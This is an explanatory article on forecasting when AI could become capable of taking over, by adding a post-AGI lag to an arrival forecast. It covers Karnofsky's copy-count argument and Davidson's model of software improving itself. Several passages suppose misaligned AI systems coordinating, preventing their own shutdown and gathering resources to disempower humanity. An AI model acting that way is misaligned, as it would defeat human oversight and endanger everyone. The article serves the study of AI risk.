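# Estimating when AI could take over by adding a lag to an AGI forecast

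## How an AGI forecast and a lag give a takeover-capability date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some researchers fear an AI takeover, in which very capable AI systems take control of the world away from people. Takeover capability is the point at which AI systems, acting together, could disempower humanity if they tried, however likely they are to try.

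Few people forecast takeover capability directly. Ajeya Cotra, who works on whether AI could take over the world, considered doing so in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 but decided against it, partly because she found it unclear what would count as a takeover. But AGI forecasts go back decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. So people commonly start from an AGI date and add a lag, the time from AGI until AI is capable of takeover.

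Takeoff is the period of growth in AI capability after AGI. A fast takeoff means a short lag. Nick Bostrom gave the classic measure of takeoff speed, the time from AGI to superintelligence, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra argues that disagreement about AI risk is now mostly disagreement about this lag. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in twenty years. Today, even people who worry little about AI often expect AGI within five or ten years, but they think it will take a very long time to transform the world. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On a fast-takeoff view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, then takes months, weeks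 or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slow-takeoff view, the feedback loop must also include the physical production of chips and machines, so the same transformation takes years. Skeptics expect research to speed up modestly or continue at its old pace. People who agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 could therefore expect takeover capability a few months later, a few years later, or never.

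Recent arrival forecasts have made the lag matter more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A SAR is an AI that can fully automate AI research and make human AI researchers obsolete. If this forecast is right, most of the remaining uncertainty about when AI could take over comes from the lag between SAR and takeover capability.

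### The sum and an invented example

Let A be the date of the starting milestone, the event from which an estimate counts its lag. Let L be the lag, and let T be the date of the end milestone, the event that the estimate treats as takeover capability or as a stand-in for it. Then T = A + L. Nobody knows A or L, so each is a probability distribution: a list of possible values with a chance attached to each. To get the chance that T falls by the end of some year t, one takes each possible arrival date a, multiplies its probability by the chance that the lag fits into the years left, and adds up the products:

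P(T ≤ t) = Σ P(A = a) × P(L ≤ t − a | A = a)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the lag doesn't depend on the arrival date, the condition after the bar makes no difference, and the same lag distribution applies to every arrival date.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two forecasters both expect AGI in 2028 (30%), 2030 (30%), 2034 (25%) or after 2040 (15%). One expects a short lag of 1 year (60%), 3 years (25%) or 10 years (15%), while the other expects a long lag of 3 years (10%), 10 years (40%) or 30 years (50%).

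The two forecasters agree about when AGI will arrive, but because they assume different lags, one puts the chance of takeover capability by the end of 2035 at 66% and the other puts it at 6%. With the short lag, an arrival in 2028 or 2030 leaves seven or five years, which is enough time for a lag of one or three years but not ten, so the chance is 85%. An arrival in 2034 leaves one year, which is enough only for the one-year lag, so the chance is 60%. The sum is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.66. With the long lag, only the three-year value is short enough, and only after an arrival in 2028 or 2030. That value has a 10% chance, so the sum is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.06.

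Adding the median lag to the median arrival date, instead of combining the full distributions, tends to give a date that is too early. Forecasts of this kind usually have long tails of late dates and long lags, and both tails carry over to the sum. In the example, the median arrival is 2030 and the median short lag is one year, so adding them gives 2031. But the chance of takeover capability by the end of 2031 is only 43.5%, and it does not pass 50% until 2033.

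The blogger Scott Alexander published an estimate of this form in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His end milestone is the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them and could survive without them. He gives a 25% chance that the lag between AGI and this point is less than 3 years, 50% that it is less than 10, and 75% that it is less than 50. He assumes no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research.

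Alexander's estimate of when AGI will arrive is better supported than his estimate of the lag. He bases the arrival date on measured trends, especially the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. The lag rests only on his own guesses about how soon AI will surpass human geniuses and how fast it will spread through the economy, and he calls the result a hand-wavy attempt to multiply some of them. The lag also has the wider spread, with quartiles of 3 and 50 years. His medians add up to 2044, while his most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s. These dates are compatible because the most likely outcome in a distribution with a long tail of late dates usually comes before the median.

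### When the lag depends on the arrival date

Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a gap under three years, but he doesn't say how the two are related. If they are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. If early AGI and a short gap always occur together, it is 25%. That is a large difference for anyone worried about the next few years.

The same thing happens in the invented example. Suppose the shortest lags go with the earliest arrivals. The one-year lag has a probability of 60%, and so do the 2028 and 2030 arrivals combined, so a one-year lag now follows each of those arrivals. The chance of takeover capability by the end of 2031 rises from 43.5% to 60%. The chance by the end of 2035 falls from 66% to 60%, because a three-year lag now always follows an arrival in 2034, which leads to 2037. Pairing the longest lags with the earliest arrivals instead lowers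 the 2031 chance and raises the 2035 chance.

| Chance of takeover capability (short lag, invented numbers) | Lag independent of arrival | Shortest lags with earliest arrivals | Longest lags with earliest arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2031 | 43.5% | 60% | 35% |
| By the end of 2035 | 66% | 60% | 70% |
| By the end of 2040 | 81% | 85% | 85% |

Early arrivals and short lags may go together mainly because both can result from full automation being easier to reach. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) measures takeoff from when AI can easily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can easily take over all of them. If full automation is not very hard to reach, the gap between those two points cannot be very large, so AI crosses it quickly. With a median guess that AGI needs 10^36 operations of training computation, using 2020 algorithms,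 the paper gives about a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 50% chance that it lasts less than three. With a guess of 10^31 operations, the chances rise to 40% and 70%. Long timelines also leave more time to exhaust the easy sources of growth. By the time AGI is close, developers may already be using most of the available chips for training, and the present way of making chips may be near its limits.

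Cotra likewise says in a footnote that someone who expects a slow takeoff should probably also expect it to start later. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early automation of coding tends to go with a fast takeoff, though partly because the modellers specified a correlation between the skills involved.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build those simulations, doubts the result. Part of him thinks a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power will have piled up by then and the first methods to cross the threshold will use it inefficiently, which presumably leaves room for quick gains. Researchers call this unexploited computing power a compute overhang. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to defend moving early. He wrote that shorter timelines are more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because the overhang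 is smaller. The argument suited OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI soon, but Kokotajlo has no such interest and also finds some force in it. He described his view as an impression he wanted to think about further, and neither he nor Altman gives a number.

Davidson describes another effect that works against the common cause. If the difficulty of AGI is fixed, but AI that can speed up research is much easier to build than AGI, takeoff is slow, and the helpful AI appears early and brings AGI forward. In his model, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years, so the 20% milestone comes five years later. This matters most for estimates that measure the lag from a point before AGI, such as when AI takes over coding.

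These arguments can all be right, because they concern different sources of uncertainty. Forecasters are least sure how hard AGI is to build, and that uncertainty suggests that early arrivals go with short lags. A compute overhang mainly affects late arrivals, so it could shorten the lag after an arrival in 2045 without lengthening the lag after one in 2028. Lags might well be short for early and late arrivals and longest for those in between. Assuming that the lag is independent of the arrival date therefore probably understates the chance of takeover capability in the next five years, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

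### Where the clock starts

T = A + L holds only if the lag L is measured from the same milestone that A forecasts. This is hard to guarantee with AGI because people define it differently. Davidson requires AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, Alexander requires AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and OpenAI requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI already, which would mean the lag had already started. Cotra disagreed, pointing out that the model could not yet manage a profitable vending machine.

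Cotra points out that people with the very shortest timelines, a year or two, are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder kind of AGI. A milder AGI comes earlier and leaves more progress to be made before superintelligence, so these people appear to believe in a longer takeoff than they would under a strict definition. As a hypothetical example, one forecaster might define AGI as a competent office assistant, expect it in 2028 and add a lag of six years. Another might define it as AI that matches professionals at everything, expect it in 2033 and add a lag of one year. Both put takeover capability in 2034, so they have no real disagreement. It would be a mistake to combine the first forecaster's AGI date with the second's lag, which would put takeover capability in 2029, five years earlier than either of them expects.

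Several writers have responded by dropping the term AGI. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced it with narrower milestones. These include the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the policy researcher Helen Toner similarly suggests talking about fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, or AI that no longer needs humans for its energy and chips. Milestones like these at least make a mismatch easy to spot.

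Adding a lag that starts before the milestone in the forecast counts some progress twice. Davidson's takeoff of about three years, for example, ends at AGI. If a forecaster dates AGI to 2034, that takeoff runs from roughly 2031 to 2034, so adding three years to get 2037 counts it twice. Davidson's best guess is that going from AGI to superintelligence takes less than a year if humanity does not choose to go slower, which puts superintelligence in 2035 at the latest. The same error occurs when someone takes a lag that runs from the Automated Coder to superintelligence and adds it to a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which counts the progress between those two milestones twice.

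Double counting can also make a date too early. AI already does some of the work of AI research, and careful arrival forecasts include the resulting speed-up before the starting milestone. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its earlier model, assuming a smaller speed-up from this automation made the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later. A reader who starts from such a forecast and then moves the final date earlier because "AI is now speeding up AI research" counts that speed-up twice. The lag should include only the acceleration that comes after the milestone.

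The formula also seems to assume that the lag is positive, which may be wrong. Davidson expects AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it can disempower humanity. So AI might be able to take over while it still fails at a tenth of what human professionals do. Similarly, Alexander suggests that an AI that is superhuman at persuasion might not need to be superhuman at much else. If these possibilities are taken seriously, the forecast should include some probability of a lag of zero or less.

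### Where the clock stops

The end milestone is at least as hard to define as AGI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, lists some of the milestones that people are counting down to. They include developing a system with particular capabilities, an impact in the physical world, a point of no return, AI research with humans functionally out of the loop, a visible takeover, and the death of every human. He thinks there are good reasons to care about all of them. But they could be years apart, so the length of the lag depends on which one a forecast uses.

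Superintelligence is the most common stand-in for takeover capability, but forecasters define it differently. The AI Futures Project requires it to exceed the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Alexander distinguishes AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields from a stronger kind that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. His median gap after AGI is 4 years for the weaker kind and 10 years for the stronger. Mowshowitz at one point uses the word for AI that can fully automate AI research, which is where other forecasters start the lag.

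Using the arrival of superintelligence to date takeover capability can give a date that is too late, if large numbers of less capable systems would be enough. It can also give one that is too early, because a superintelligence in a data centre still depends on people for electricity and repairs. For this reason, Cotra prefers to forecast when an AI population could sustain itself without humans. She does not treat self-sufficiency as strictly necessary, since AI systems might seize and keep control while people still did some of the physical work for them.

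A point of no return is also different from takeover capability. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date that matters for planning is the day people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do so, which may be years before any AI is in charge. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and other developers are about to release their own. In another, weak and narrow AIs earn so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and propaganda has left governments and AI projects unable to take the danger seriously. An AI that might have takeover capability exists only in the first example, so Kokotajlo's point of no return can come well before takeover capability. Alexander's point of no return is closer to takeover capability, because he requires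 that humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, though he also counts cases in which AI merely controls too much of the economy and government for people to change course.

### Capability and event

A completed takeover requires more than capability, because AI systems also have to attempt it and succeed. Davidson notes that human decisions about deployment limit AI's effects on the world for as long as AI systems go along with them. If the systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, their impact could jump when they collectively realise they can disempower humanity and attempt it. This could happen as soon as they are capable of takeover, years later, or never.

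*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) shows how much a forecast of AI capability can differ from a forecast of losing control. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and formerly led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend. He wrote the statement in September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. His capability forecast adds a lag to an arrival date. He wrote that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years, and that within six months after that, the world might see more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed that this would produce superintelligence. In a footnote, he estimated the probability of an irreversible and catastrophic loss of control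 at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

By mid-November Christiano had become more worried. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of AI actually taking over or disempowering humanity in that year at more like 10% than 1%. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes another passage, in which he called it urgent to find out whether the world is three, six or twelve months from AI that could overthrow the government. The word "could" makes that a question about capability. The headline of a news report the next day, Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), gave only the estimate for an actual takeover.

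Dividing 10% by one third does not give a valid estimate, of about 30%, for how often a superintelligence would take over. The one-in-three figure is conditional on development not slowing, whereas the 10% figure includes the chance that it slows. Christiano put the risk at significantly more than 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that would slow them substantially. The one-year limit also affects the two figures differently, since a superintelligence that appears in the eleventh month counts in full towards the capability figure but has only weeks left in which to take over.

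The probability of the event also depends on how the event is defined. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a lecture from the same month in which Christiano gave maybe 20% to the possibility that within a year misaligned AI would stop his listeners from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage. That figure is about twice the 10%, and it covers more than a takeover. He also said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Christiano had warned in September that such figures express his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that gives stable estimates. Even so, the figures are not interchangeable. Someone who took the 10% as his chance of takeover capability within the year would be using less than a third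 of the figure he gave for superintelligence alone.

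## Karnofsky's argument from the number of copies

The shortest lag comes from the view that AI could take over without becoming superintelligent. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for this view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. Earlier arguments, such as Bostrom's, relied on AI with abilities far beyond any human's. Karnofsky does not reject those arguments, but he thinks AI would be dangerous even with roughly human abilities. So many such systems could be running that, if they worked together against humanity, they would outnumber people and have more resources.

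Karnofsky's starting milestone is a single AI system that can do more or less the same intellectual tasks as a human, meaning anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. His end milestone is when AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined, by killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside whether they would try to, so the essay is about takeover capability. He gives no figure for the lag, but his argument implies that it is close to zero, because the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run a huge number of copies of it as soon as training ended.

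### The 2022 calculation

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Researchers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The calculation is one division:

copies that can run for a year = training compute ÷ compute that one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky took his inputs from Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI will need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train and use 10^14 FLOP per second to run. Dividing the training compute by the compute used per second gives 10^16 seconds of running time for one copy. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the training compute could run about 300 million copies for a year.

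That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. Comparing headcounts understates the amount of work, because copies don't sleep. A copy that runs all week works 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour week. At human speed, 300 million copies would therefore match the hours of about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

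The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training run would cut the number to 30 million. His training run also uses about ten times the compute that the report expects to be available in 2036. He points out that using central estimates throughout would give more copies, because the training run would be larger still, but AI would then arrive later. His argument therefore implies that a later arrival means more copies at the start, which supports Kokotajlo's suspicion that late takeoffs could be very fast.

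For a language model, the model's size cancels out of the division. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data, and generating text takes about two per parameter for each token. The compute used to train a model on some number of tokens can therefore generate about three times as many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, assumes in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, 300 million copies would generate about 3.3 × 10^17 tokens in a year. For the training compute to be enough to run them, developers would have to train the model on about 1.1 × 10^17 tokens.

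That much training data would equal roughly eight months of the world's AI traffic, based on an estimate cited by Epoch AI that all AI providers together process about 4 × 10^16 tokens a quarter. If developers run short of data and spend their extra computing power on bigger models, each copy takes more computing power to run and the number of copies stops growing. This limit is not firm, because models can also learn from their own attempts at tasks, which supplies more tokens.

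### The count with 2025 and 2026 figures

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is two thousand times less than 10^30. Newer runs are probably larger, since the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that running a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5, takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At 35 tokens a second, one copy would use between 3.5 × 10^12 and 2.1 × 10^13 FLOP per second, which is less than Karnofsky assumed. If a model with Grok 4's training compute needed this much to run, that training compute could run between 750,000 and 4.5 million copies for a year. Even this range is too high, because generating text uses only part of a chip's capacity, which Denain and colleagues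 assume is 5% to 30%.

Denain and colleagues themselves start from the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models, instead of those it needs for training. They estimate that these made up 44% of its computing power, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. From this hardware and from ChatGPT's message traffic, they estimate that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. They then ask how many tokens equal one person's working day, and answer in two ways:

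- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. If one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought, OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers.
- On software tasks collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

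Combining the two gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. One worker here means as much output as a human produces in a day, on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many workers a human-level AI could supply if it took as much compute to run as GPT-5. Estimates based on the human brain are much lower. If a human mind takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the same chips could run only about 100,000 workers.

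Capacity has grown quickly since then. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI, November 2026). The figures differ because the first comes from an index that also covers memory and communication between chips (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026).

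Multiplying 7 million by 4.6 gives about 32 million digital workers for OpenAI in the second half of 2026, with a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion. Using the growth in raw computing capacity instead gives 18 million. Both figures assume that OpenAI's capacity grew at the world's rate, that it still uses 44% of its chips to run models, and that its current models need as many tokens per task and as much computing per token as GPT-5 did. The last assumption is the weakest, because OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models.

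*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes an estimate for the whole world. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies this by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent is one continuously running session of a model. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, which implies roughly 33 to 167 million agents. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes that number as the upper bound.

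| Estimate | Computing power counted | Speed and hours assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, for about 2036 | One training run of 10^30 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP per second, all year | 300 million copies |
| Same division with Grok 4's training compute | One training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 35 tokens a second at GPT-5's cost, all year | 0.75–4.5 million copies |
| Denain and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 240,000 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day | 7 million workers |
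| The same, multiplied by 4.6 | As above, about a year later | As above | 32 million workers |
| Li and Bye, top models | All AI chips made 2025–2027 | Sessions run nonstop; 40-hour human week | 140–700 million workers |

So Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies could be running by about 2028, well before his date of 2036, but only if we count all the world's new chips. A single developer's training compute would fall far short of running that many.

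### How many copies are enough

Karnofsky calls the first few hundred million copies a starting point, and does not claim they could defeat humanity on the day they start running. Each might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, so together they could earn money and rent more hardware. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same chips, a feedback loop that Davidson has modelled in detail. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

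The comparison is persuasive for a population as large as humanity's, which is what Karnofsky means by a "civilization-level problem". But if takeover needs numbers on that scale, the lag is the time it takes to reach them. Suppose human-level AI arrives at the end of 2027 and runs on all the chips in Li and Bye's estimate. To match the hours of 5 billion full-time workers, the 140 to 700 million would have to grow between 7-fold and 36-fold. That would take about 1.3 to 2.3 years if capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing only 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would take two to four years. If human-level AI needed as little computing power to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro, there would be no wait.

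Parity with the human workforce is an arbitrary threshold. Small groups have overthrown much larger ones, and a large population can fail to use its numbers. Karnofsky offers no way to calculate the threshold, and no one has data on how many human-level AI systems a takeover would require.

### Running costs and busy chips

The first human-level AI may need a lot of hardware to run. Models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens, which is largely why Denain and colleagues' count falls from 80 million to 7 million. Long inputs also increase the hardware needed, because long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate between 0.5 and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on request length.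 At 35 tokens a second per session, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million simultaneous sessions. Agents tend to need long inputs, so the lower figure is more relevant to a takeover.

High running costs would probably delay Karnofsky's scenario by a few years at most. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the first human-level AI cost a hundred times as much to run as Karnofsky assumed, a hundredth as many copies could run. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall a hundredfold in about two years, so a lag near zero would become a lag of a year or two, provided that the trend continues for human-level AI.

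Most of the chips are also already in use. Epoch AI's proxies for demand have been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to meet it has been growing 3.4-fold, so spare chips may become scarce. Li and Bye mention a case in which only 20% of computing power serves paying customers. If only that fifth were available to human-level agents, their figure of 140 to 700 million workers would fall to 28 to 140 million.

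How much this matters depends on which AI systems are trying to take over. Karnofsky expects companies to run huge numbers of human-level AI systems because doing so is profitable. In that case, the systems serving customers are part of the population he is worried about, and demand makes that population larger. But they can't work at full speed on both a takeover and their customers' tasks. If they stopped working for their customers, the customers would notice and the company would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. A single AI system trying to act alone would instead be competing with everyone else for chips.

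### Whether the copies add up

A hundred million copies of one model are less useful than a hundred million different people with the same average ability. Because the copies share the same training, they tend to make the same mistakes, and a thousand copies checking a plan may all miss a flaw that one person with an unusual background would spot. Extra copies still help with work that can be split into separate pieces. Denain and colleagues point out that AI systems could also gain knowledge much faster than humans do if they learn from their work and share what they learn. How these effects balance is unknown, but treating each copy as one more independent expert probably overstates their combined ability.

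Large totals also require different companies' systems to cooperate. OpenAI, a leading developer, had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in the autumn of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's total above 15 million in January 2026, so OpenAI had around 7% of it. Epoch AI also notes that much of the world's AI compute is held outside the top labs.

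Karnofsky considers the objection that competing companies and governments would hold one another in check. He replies that this doesn't help if the AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, because what matters then is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. His reply is correct given that premise, but depends heavily on it. Willingness to cooperate affects whether AI systems would attempt a takeover, but their capability to carry one out depends on whether rival companies' systems could trust one another while people and other AI systems watched them, which can't be determined from the number of copies. When readers pressed him on this, Karnofsky said he would feel extremely nervous if the main argument against catastrophe were that the AIs would fail to team up.

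Karnofsky has a similar answer to people who expect warning signs. He expects some too, but points out that civil wars and revolutions also have them, and that people can still go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win together.

A critic who worked through the 2036 scenario soon after it appeared objected that a training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output at the time. Governments would therefore probably pay for much of it and decide how to use the result. They might put the copies to work on military projects and on securing raw materials, and rival states would try to catch up or interfere. The critic also doubted that any organisation could find useful work for hundreds of millions of new staff within a year. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep up or the chips will produce a glut of agents.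 Even so, the critic found a takeover plausible and thought Karnofsky's conclusion did not depend on such large numbers.

### Workers without hands

Karnofsky's copies can do only what a person could do from a computer. Epoch AI has estimated that automating all remote work would double the size of the economy in the most conservative scenario and multiply it more than tenfold in an optimistic one, which the estimate's author thinks is more likely. But these gains depend on people continuing to do the physical work, and people would have good reason to stop if the AI systems turned against them.

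People could also switch the copies off. Karnofsky accepts that this makes things harder for the AI systems, but he thinks a large population of them could probably find a way to prevent shutdown and then build up enough resources to overpower humanity. Building up those resources takes time. More copies can speed up research and planning, but they still have to wait for experiments, construction and deliveries, and research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Karnofsky expects that, by default, companies and armies will give AI systems control of many robots and weapons. They might have done so by 2036, and the wait could then be short. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, before that has happened, the number of copies is a poor guide to the length of the wait. The lag would then depend on whether AI systems could rely on people for physical work or would first need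 enough machines of their own, which is the question behind Cotra's self-sufficiency milestone.

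## Davidson's model of software improving itself

AI research is one job that Karnofsky's copies could do using only the chips they run on. If their research made them better researchers, progress could keep speeding up, and the lag after human-level AI could be short even without robots. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy turned the idea into a quantitative model, which underlies his guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence. Later estimates of a short lag build on this model.

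### How automation feeds back into effective compute

The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power of a training run multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with half as many operations, each operation counts double. For the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

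Davidson guessed that training AGI takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He first estimated how long developers would take to cross this gap if nobody put the AI systems to work. Effective compute would grow about threefold a year, so they would need about eight years. When he modeled human investment more carefully and included more bottlenecks, the estimate rose to 12 years.

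Automation then cut it to five. In the simulation, each larger training run produces AI that can do more of the tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Research speeds up, more money is available for training, and the next step up in effective compute comes sooner. The tasks that AI can't yet do slow the loop, because doing one task very fast only partly makes up for another that has to wait for a person. Davidson also ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible. The median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

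All of those years fall before AGI. Davidson's argument about the lag after AGI is much shorter, and he said it had not been his main focus. AGI would let developers multiply their software research effort by more than ten, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort gives ten times the speed, software efficiency doubles about every five weeks. That allows ten doublings in a year, a thousandfold gain. This assumes that the extra researchers don't mostly duplicate one another's work, and that new ideas don't become harder to find so quickly that the pace collapses.

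The model doesn't show when AI could take over, because it can't calculate when AI becomes superhuman at persuasion or deception. Davidson's own judgement was that AI would very likely be able to take over by the time it could replace all human cognitive work.

### Returns to software research

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines whether ideas get harder to find too quickly. Its starting milestone is AI that can replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies, which is close to the Superhuman AI Researcher and may come before AGI. Eth and Davidson then suppose that the amount of hardware stays constant. If software progress still keeps accelerating, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

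They explain the mechanism with a toy example in which research papers stand for units of progress. One AI writes one paper a month. After two papers, software has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Ideas are now harder to find, so the second doubling takes three papers, but two AIs write those in a month and a half. The third doubling takes 4.5 papers, which four AIs write in just over a month. Progress speeds up because the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

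If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers. Those doublings last two months, three months and four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

Eth and Davidson capture this in one number, the returns to software research, or r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They count software as having doubled when AI's research output rises by as much as it would from running twice as many copies, so r covers smarter AI as well as AI that needs less compute to run.

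The speed of the explosion follows from r in two steps. One software doubling takes 1/r doublings of total research, which means that total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The research that each new doubling takes grows by this same factor. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled, which halves the time that any given amount of research takes. The doubling ratio, the length of one doubling divided by the length of the doubling before it, is therefore

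doubling ratio = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the ratio is 1 and software grows at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the ratio is below 1 and each doubling is faster than the last. For example, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before if r is 3, and 35% longer if r is 0.7.

### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes four months. This is cautious, because Eth and Davidson estimate that AI efficiency already doubles about every six months and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. If effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, this gain equals roughly three years of recent progress from software and hardware together.

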